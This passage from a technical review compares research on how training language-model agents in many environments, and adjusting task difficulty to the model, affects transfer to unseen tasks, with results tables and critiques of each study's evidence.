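| No environment | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
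| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the model's score by 41 points in the environment it trained on and by 3.4 points in the others. Training in WebShop, for instance, added 57.9 points there and 4.8 elsewhere. BabyAI, which has only 90 test tasks, accounts for most of the improvement in unfamiliar environments, because training in any other environment raised the BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points. Without the BabyAI scores, the average gain in unfamiliar environments is about 1.7 points.

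Training in BabyAI lowered the average score in four other environments by 3.2 points. Almost all of the drop came from WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. In the other three, the BabyAI agent did slightly better on average than the untrained model.

### Possible causes of good and bad transfer

Xi and colleagues suggest that the BabyAI agent failed in the shop because BabyAI, unlike the other environments, lists the available actions at every step. The agent may have learned to pick from the list instead of working out what to do, so it would struggle in a shop where it has to write its own search queries.

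Xi and colleagues also think prior knowledge matters. Agents improved more easily in TextCraft and BabyAI, which require little knowledge of the world. They struggled in ALFWorld and SearchQA. The researchers attribute this to strict checking of commands and infrequent rewards. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so the agent gets no feedback on what it did wrong.

Training in one environment can help in another that requires the same skill. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products, while the agent trained in SearchQA searched for the important details and found the right item.

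These explanations rest on examples and on a language model's classification of the agents' mistakes. The researchers didn't test their main explanation directly by removing the list of actions from BabyAI or adding one to WebShop. Their results for a smaller model count against that explanation. After the same BabyAI training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 15.3 to 28.4 in WebShop but fell from 13.2 to 4.5 in ALFWorld. If reliance on the list caused the larger model's failure in WebShop, it's unclear why the smaller one improved there.

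The explanation for ALFWorld has a similar problem. Agents trained in other environments often got worse in ALFWorld but usually improved in TextCraft, which also checks commands strictly and gives a reward only at the end. The paper's classification lists the same five properties for both environments.

### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues then trained the larger model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The agents mostly kept their earlier skills. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, the model scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft, about the same as the agents that had specialised in each. Some agents did get worse in the first environment. For example, the TextCraft score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after further training in SearchQA.

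Training in a second environment didn't reliably improve scores in unseen ones. Averaged over all the pairs, agents trained in two environments scored 3.8 points above the untrained model in the three they hadn't practised, compared with 3.4 points for agents trained in a single environment. The choice of pair mattered far more: training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised scores in the other three by 15 points on average, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 5.

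The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good place to start. They also found that training in BabyAI later could lower an agent's score in WebShop, even if it had never trained there. The WebShop score of an agent trained in TextCraft fell from 38.3 to 23.0 after it moved on to BabyAI. Agents that had already trained in WebShop or SearchQA lost little or nothing in WebShop, perhaps because they had learned to write search queries.

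Mixing all five environments in one training run produced strong scores in each. Training in the five one after another worked about as well, though agents sometimes forgot part of what they had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA. But the agents were tested only in environments they had trained in, so their scores don't show whether training on a mixture helps in an unseen one.

### Other studies of environment scaling

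Going from one agent environment to two is a much smaller change than going from one puzzle generator to 256. Several groups have compared larger collections or carefully compared small ones.

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared two sets of 20,000 problems each. In the first, every problem was to write a program that matches given inputs and outputs. The second had 5,000 of these problems and 5,000 each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

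Qwen3-8B scored clearly higher in maths after training on the mixed set, even though neither set contained maths problems. In programming, it was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The same researchers found little benefit from increasing a set of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000, so variety seems to have mattered more than the number of problems. However, they didn't train on 20,000 problems of any of the other three kinds, so one of those kinds alone might have produced the maths improvement.

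Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, built 110 environments for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. These are 16 desktop programs and 94 imitations of web applications. Using reinforcement learning to compare many collections of environments would have cost too much, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 complete tasks and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to imitate Claude's successful attempts. They compared training on 3,000 attempts from 10 environments, 3,000 from 80, and 6,000 from 80.

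Training on 80 environments instead of 10 modestly improved results on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Doubling the number of attempts improved them considerably more. Wang and colleagues conclude that more environments provide a benefit that more data can't replace. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never trained a model on 6,000 attempts from 10 environments. It also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from its own mistakes as well as its successes.

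Agents can also work by calling software functions, such as one that books a hotel. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, trained models to do this in 50, 75 or 85 environments. Models of all three sizes improved on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, with each increase in the number of environments. The researchers describe the smaller gain from the last increase as diminishing returns. But that increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 for the one before, so we would expect a smaller gain even if every environment were equally useful. Larger collections probably also contained more training tasks.

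| Study | Environments compared | Equal amount of data? | Training method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1, 4, 16 and 256 | yes | reinforcement learning | better on 50 held-out generators at every step |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | 1 and 4 | yes | reinforcement learning | better in maths, mixed in programming |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 and 80 | yes | imitation | modest improvement |
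| Xu and colleagues | 50, 75 and 85 | not stated | imitation, then reinforcement learning | better at every step |

The number of environments is a poor guide to performance when different groups built them. Xu and colleagues compared their 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 85 environments, with versions of the same model trained on two other collections. Theirs scored 48.5 on multi-turn BFCL, while the version trained on EnvScaler's 191 environments scored 45.0 and the one trained on Agent World Model's 526 scored 40.8. Among the 8-billion-parameter versions, the one trained on EnvScaler scored highest. The collections also differ in their tasks and training methods, so the comparison gives little evidence about which of these differences matters.

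### How much is new in the test?

These studies test generalisation in different ways. In the puzzle experiment, the problems are new but the model still answers a written question. On BFCL, the functions are unfamiliar, but the agent has already practised calling functions. An agent trained on BabyAI and tested on WebShop faces new goals, commands and feedback.

*CUA-Gym* tests the same trained agents on two benchmarks. The desktop programs in its training collection include office software and programming tools, and OSWorld-Verified tests similar kinds of program. WebArena uses copies of websites that don't appear in the collection. After reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' smaller model gained 7.6 points on OSWorld-Verified and 3.7 on WebArena, while their larger one, with 397 billion parameters, gained 10.4 and 2.0. The agents carried some skill over to new websites, where they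 could still click and type as before, but they gained more in the more familiar setting. Part of this difference may be due to the benchmarks' differing difficulty rather than familiarity.

The content can change completely if the skill stays the same. Kabra and colleagues trained agents to search their fictional encyclopedias, then tested them on six sets of questions about real or altered Wikipedia articles. All four models improved on all six. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which measure how closely its answers match the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100:

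| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 64.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.1 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 44.7 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 23.6 | 39.1 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 15.6 | 40.6 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 35.4 |

These gains are far larger than most of those in Xi and colleagues' study, even though the agent trained in only one kind of environment. In both training and testing, the agent had to split a question into steps, search for each missing fact and combine the results. The agent may have improved partly by learning the required format for searches and answers.

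Training on real Wikipedia questions teaches that format too, so it makes a better comparison. Kabra and colleagues trained other copies on the same number of questions from a 2018 version of Wikipedia. These copies did better on the three older benchmarks, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which draw on the same version. Their advantage shrank on the newer benchmarks and disappeared for the Qwen models.

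The two SynthWorlds tests suggest one reason is that agents trained on real articles can sometimes answer from memory, while agents in a fictional world have to search. The tests contain matching questions, but one version replaces real names and facts with invented ones, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 8 points lower on the invented version. Training in the fictional world removed this difference, while training on Wikipedia preserved or widened it.

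### Amount of information and planning

Other researchers have tried to identify which environments are good for training. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory called SciWorld, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

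Scores outside the training environment usually fell. All 12 fell for the starting model that was trained separately in each of the four environments. The version trained in ALFWorld lost the most, falling from 38.3% to 30.5% in WebShop and from 18.0% to 10.0% in SciWorld. The version trained in SciWorld lost about 2 points in each of the other three environments.

Forgetting partly explains these falls. Llama could complete almost no WebShop or SciWorld tasks at first, so before the main experiment Liu and colleagues had it imitate examples from every environment except Sokoban: WebShop, SciWorld and ALFWorld. They also ran a version that began with a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop instead. After training in Sokoban, the WebShop score of that version fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the score of the version that had imitated examples fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The examples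 protected the skills they covered, but training in other environments then lowered Sokoban scores more.

To explain the differences, Liu and colleagues measured how much text describes each situation and how many steps a task takes. They ranked each training environment on the three other tests and added up the ranks, so the best possible total is 3.

| Training environment | Average characters per state | Average steps | Sum of ranks elsewhere |
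|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Environments with a lot of information and long plans did best, but four environments are too few to establish a general rule. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of planning. Every failed attempt counts as 50 steps, so the measure mainly reflects how often the model failed. In Sokoban, the model solved about 14% of puzzles, and failures contribute about 43 of the average 44 steps.

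Models do not seem to forget more simply because they learn more from their training. ALFWorld did produce both the largest improvement in its own tasks and the greatest losses elsewhere. But when Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agents for twice as long, the agents' improvement in Sokoban rose from about 36 points to 68, more than ALFWorld had produced, and they still did better in other environments than the agents trained in ALFWorld.

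The researchers then changed the amount of information directly. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to the description, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. The goals, commands and rewards stayed the same. Of 15 scores in other environments, 11 rose, three fell and one didn't change. The largest improvements were close to 10 points, and the average was about 3.

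This is better evidence than the comparison between environments, because little else changed. Adding irrelevant text resembles applying the random image filters that made CoinRun agents less sensitive to backgrounds. But irrelevant text lengthens a description without adding useful information, so agents may have benefited from learning to ignore distractions rather than from handling richer information. The added text also mostly reduced how much training lowered scores, and only one of the 15 scores ended up above the starting model's.

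Nobody changed the planning depth of these environments in the same way. The closest evidence comes from Kabra and colleagues, who trained agents on different types of question. Questions that required following a chain of linked facts produced most of the transfer to real searches. Questions that compared two people mainly helped with similar comparisons in the real benchmarks. Adding conditions to a question made transfer worse, because of the search-box shortcut described earlier. More complicated questions therefore help only if the agent has to answer them in a way that also works elsewhere.

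### Realistic simulations or abstract puzzles?

Realism on its own doesn't predict transfer well. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but Liu and colleagues' ALFWorld agents did worse in SciWorld than agents trained on Sokoban. Skills learned from Kabra and colleagues' fictional people and Zeng and colleagues' number puzzles also carried over to more realistic tests. But BabyAI, which is just as abstract, produced the worst average transfer in Xi and colleagues' experiments with the larger model.

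Realistic environments have an advantage when an agent has to learn a particular kind of interface. Sudoku gives no practice in finding an export button or recovering from a rejected function call. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in environments based on documentation for real software, and its success rate on MCP-Atlas, which uses real software services, rose from 5.2% to 13.8%. They didn't compare this with training in abstract environments, so it isn't clear how much the realism contributed.

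They did test a narrower kind of realism, by training models to imitate either 250 examples with very explicit requests or 250 with vaguer, more natural ones. The natural requests raised scores on multi-turn BFCL by 0.4 to 1.0 points, depending on model size.

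## How should task difficulty change as a language model improves?

Most generators have adjustable difficulty, so a developer must choose the difficulty as well as the number of environments. A language model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves, so the useful range of difficulty changes as the model improves. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models trained on problems matched to their current ability did better than models trained on a fixed range of difficulty. Most methods for matching difficulty reuse attempts the model makes anyway, but some need many more attempts.

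### Why GRPO needs both right and wrong answers

A model trained with GRPO, the method used in the one-problem experiments, learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. Unlike PPO, as Li and colleagues point out, GRPO has no network that predicts the expected reward, so it compares each answer's reward only with the group's average.

The table shows the advantages in a group of eight answers, where a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With four right answers, for example, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

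| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score | 0 |

The last column is the learnability score from the work on games. It equals the variance of the eight rewards, so it is zero exactly when all eight are the same and GRPO gets no learning signal.

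In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) derive an approximate upper limit on how much one training update can improve a model. For methods that only subtract the average reward, the limit is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of answering correctly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes this dependence as long as some answers are right and some are wrong. They note that several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero model worked much better without the division.

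An upper limit rules out large gains from problems with low learnability, but it doesn't guarantee gains from problems with high learnability. If a prompt asks for the result of a coin flip, the model will be right about half the time, so the problem has high learnability, but the model will learn nothing useful.

### RLVE's rule

Zeng and colleagues give each of their environments its own range of difficulty levels and raise it as the model improves:

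1. The lower and upper limits both start at 0.
2. For each new problem, the program picks a level at random from the range.
3. It counts the model's attempts at the upper limit and how many of them are correct. It ignores attempts at lower levels.
4. After at least 128 attempts, or 16 on each of eight problems, it checks the accuracy. If this is 90% or more, the upper limit rises by one. The counts then return to zero whether or not the limit rose.
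5. The range holds at most four levels, so once it is full, the lower limit rises together with the upper one.

In the sorting environment, a list at level *d* has roughly 3 × 1.1^*d* numbers, which is about 3 at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20. After three increases, the range is 0 to 3. With made-up results, the next two increases might go like this:

| Current range | Correct attempts at the upper limit | Accuracy | New range |
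|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 118 of 128 | 92% | 1 to 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 109 of 128 | 85% | 1 to 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 117 of 128 | 91% | 2 to 5 |

Waiting for 90% may not be too cautious, even though learnability is highest at 50%. A model that makes 16 attempts at a problem it solves 90% of the time has about an 81% chance of getting a mixture of right and wrong answers. A more serious limitation is that the range never moves down, even if the model gets worse at the task.

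### Adaptive and fixed ranges

Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed ranges (0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base separately on sorting and multiplication, and tracked the share of prompts that produced a mixture of rewards.

With the range from 0 to 1, this share eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered the hardest problems available, and it stopped learning. With the wide ranges, some prompts stayed useful, but far fewer than with the adaptive range. Many of the sorting problems in the widest range were impossible for the model to solve. By the formula above, a list at level 100 has about 41,000 numbers, but the model could write at most 8,192 tokens.

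Useless prompts also waste computing time. Zeng and colleagues train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards a prompt if all attempts at it earn the same reward, and draws new prompts until it has 128 useful ones. With 16 attempts per prompt, collecting them takes about 4,100 attempts if half of the prompts are useful and about 20,500 if only a tenth are. In either case, the model learns from 2,048 of those attempts.

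The adaptive range also led to better results on new problems of the trained kind and on the 50 held-out generators. On the trained task, the range from 0 to 20 came closest, helped by test problems drawn from almost exactly those levels, but the adaptive range still matched or beat it.

A developer could find a good fixed range for one environment by trial and error, but this is impractical for hundreds. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments together, the upper limits after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12. A limit still at 0 means that the model never reached 90% on even the easiest problems, and the rule cannot make them any easier. All four models did better on held-out generators when trained with adaptive ranges than when trained with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment.

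That fixed range is a rather weak baseline, because eight of its 21 levels are harder than any level the adaptive runs reached, and the held-out test used only levels 0 to 4. A fixed range of 0 to 4 would have been a stronger baseline.

The rule also reacts slowly when training uses many environments. If each step draws 384 problems from 256 environments, each environment gets one or two, and only about a quarter of those are at its upper limit. Collecting enough of these for a single accuracy check could take around 20 steps.

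### Lowering difficulty and replacing environments

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, let difficulty fall as well as rise. After each step, the difficulty *d* of an environment changes according to

d_new = d + β(accuracy − target),

within fixed limits, where β sets the speed of adjustment. For example, if β is 1 and the target is 50%, an accuracy of 80% raises the difficulty from 2.0 to 2.3. If the generator then makes ten problems, three come from level 3 and seven from level 2.

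SCALER trains a model on 64 environments at a time, drawn from a pool of 2,739 that a language model helped build from programming-competition problems. It replaces an environment when the environment's difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, when the model being trained has failed every attempt for five steps, or when the environment has spent five steps at its maximum difficulty. Replaced environments go back into the pool because the model may be able to learn from them later.

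Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 54.3 on five reasoning benchmarks after training with SCALER, compared with 53.5 with RLVE and 51.1 with the fixed DeepMath-103K problems. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the scores were 40.2, 37.8 and 39.1, in the same order. SCALER and RLVE use different environments as well as different difficulty rules, so we can't tell from these scores which rule is better. In a more direct test of SCALER's rule, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse when difficulty was set at random. It also did worse when SCALER didn't replace environments.

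SCALER may be sensitive to its settings, although Xu and colleagues describe it as insensitive to them. When they waited ten steps instead of five before retiring environments that were impossible or at maximum difficulty, the smaller model's average fell to 38.1, almost the same as RLVE's.

### Testing problems before training on them

Foster and colleagues' method, also called LILO, works with fixed sets of questions that have no difficulty settings. At each training step, it draws four times as many questions as it needs and has the model try each one eight times. It then trains the model on the quarter with the highest learnability.

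The researchers added LILO to PPO, GRPO and VinePPO, a version of PPO that estimates the value of each step in a solution by making many extra attempts at the problem. The speed-up is how many times fewer training steps LILO needed to match the best score of the run without it.

| Training method | Question set | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Speed-up in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
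| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 |

Better selection did not prevent overfitting. On GSM8K, a set of about 8,000 grade-school maths problems, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. LILO raised training accuracy faster but left the ratio of training to test accuracy unchanged. In games, Rutherford and colleagues had reused each selection of levels for 50 updates. Foster and colleagues found that reusing a selection made language models overfit badly, so LILO makes a new selection at every step.

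A fixed set can also run short of suitable questions. Late in the VinePPO run on GSM8K, the researchers had to double the number of candidate questions to find enough. When they continued training a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, LILO still found plenty of questions with high learnability, but the model barely improved.

### Rewriting tasks around an agent's failures

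Tasks for agents often have neither a difficulty setting nor thousands of alternatives to choose from. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) changes existing tasks without altering the underlying program. If an ALFWorld task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the system can make it harder by hiding the mug in a closed drawer or shortening the room descriptions. If the agent keeps failing, the system can make the task easier by cleaning the mug in advance. The original verifier still checks the result, which avoids the errors common in model-written verifiers.

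A language model examines five of the agent's attempts at the original task, looks for a weakness and changes the task to target it. The agent then tries the changed task five times. If the new version is too easy or impossible, the language model can revise it, for up to five rounds in total.

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on the original tasks and another on the changed ones. Training on the changed tasks raised the success rate from 81.4% to 87.9% on ALFWorld tests with familiar arrangements of objects, but with unfamiliar arrangements the rate fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. In WebShop, it rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. The researchers don't report how much these scores vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

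The system can also run out of useful ways to change the tasks. In a separate experiment on software tasks, the agent's weights stayed fixed and it learned by collecting written advice. By the third round, the agent succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the training tasks, and the system failed to produce an acceptable harder version of any of those tasks.

### When the settings don't match what the model finds hard

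RLVE's rule relies on higher levels being harder for the model. If level 6 of some environment were harder than levels 7 and 8, the model could get stuck there and never reach them. Zeng and colleagues designed their levels to avoid this, but many generators have several settings with no obvious order. In a task called Dice, for example, the model calculates the probability of a given result, and the settings control the number of dice and the number of faces on each. It isn't clear whether five six-sided dice make a harder problem than three twenty-sided ones.

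In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) treat each combination of settings as a separate level and don't rank the levels in advance. They score each problem by a simple estimate of regret. If the model solves it in *s* of *n* attempts, the score is 1 − *s*/*n*, except that a problem it never solves gets zero. A problem solved once in eight attempts scores 0.875 and one solved four times scores 0.5, whereas learnability would favour the second. The method therefore concentrates on problems the model can only just solve.

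It trains mostly on the combinations with the highest average scores. It keeps adding new ones, either by changing one setting of a useful combination or by choosing settings at random. This closely resembles ACCEL, which makes small edits to useful game levels.

After 500 steps of training on Dice, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71.8% of problems from combinations it had not trained on. It solved 31.2% when trained with prioritised level replay on a fixed set of combinations, and 23.4% when trained on new combinations drawn at random. When Faro and colleagues stopped making small changes to useful combinations, the score fell from 71.8% to 33.5%, so most of the gain depended on those changes.

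The gains were smaller in other tasks. In Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, the score was 50.9%, compared with 44.7% for the best alternative. In decimal arithmetic it was 34.7%, compared with 31.0%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Faro and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single generator, so the results don't measure performance in held-out environments. They also didn't compare their method with RLVE or SCALER, which might do just as well when the levels have a clear order.

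### Do the gains remain at equal compute?

These methods need very different numbers of extra attempts:

| Method | Extra attempts |
|---|---|
| Discarding prompts with uniform rewards | as many as it keeps if half of the prompts are useful, nine times as many if a tenth are |
| LILO | about four times the usual total with 8 attempts per question, a few per cent more with 500 |
| RLVE's and SCALER's difficulty rules | none |
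| Frontier Learning | none |
| EnvHarness | 10 to 30 per task, plus the work of the model that writes the changes |

LILO can reduce the number of training steps while increasing the total number of attempts. With PPO on MATH, it reached the same accuracy in 2.5 times fewer steps but made four times as many attempts in each, so it used about 1.6 times as many attempts overall. It still took only about half the time, because most of each step was spent updating the network. Without LILO, the update took 200 seconds per step and the attempts took 20, so making four times as many attempts lengthened a step from 220 seconds to 280.

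With GRPO, the speed-up was only 1.5, so LILO would be slower overall if generating attempts normally took up more than a sixth of each step. Zeng and colleagues say this is typically the bottleneck in this kind of training. Foster and colleagues reply that LILO often reaches a higher final accuracy, which the ordinary method wouldn't reach with more sampling. That is a good reason to use LILO when final accuracy matters more than training time.

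RLVE's advantage over wide fixed difficulty ranges probably holds at equal compute. The runs with wide ranges did worse after the same number of training steps, even though they needed more attempts per step because DAPO replaces prompts that give no learning signal.

The most direct comparison is Faro and colleagues' experiment with Dice. They gave their method and DAPO's filtering the same total of 256,000 attempts. Their method scored 71.8%, and DAPO's filtering scored 25.4%. This is only one task, though, and equal attempts may not mean equal compute, because harder problems can require longer answers.

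EnvHarness needs between 1,000 and 3,000 attempts to change 100 tasks before training on them begins. In their main comparisons, Huang and colleagues gave each method the same number of environments but not the same number of attempts, so an agent that spent those extra attempts practising the original tasks might have narrowed the gap with EnvHarness.
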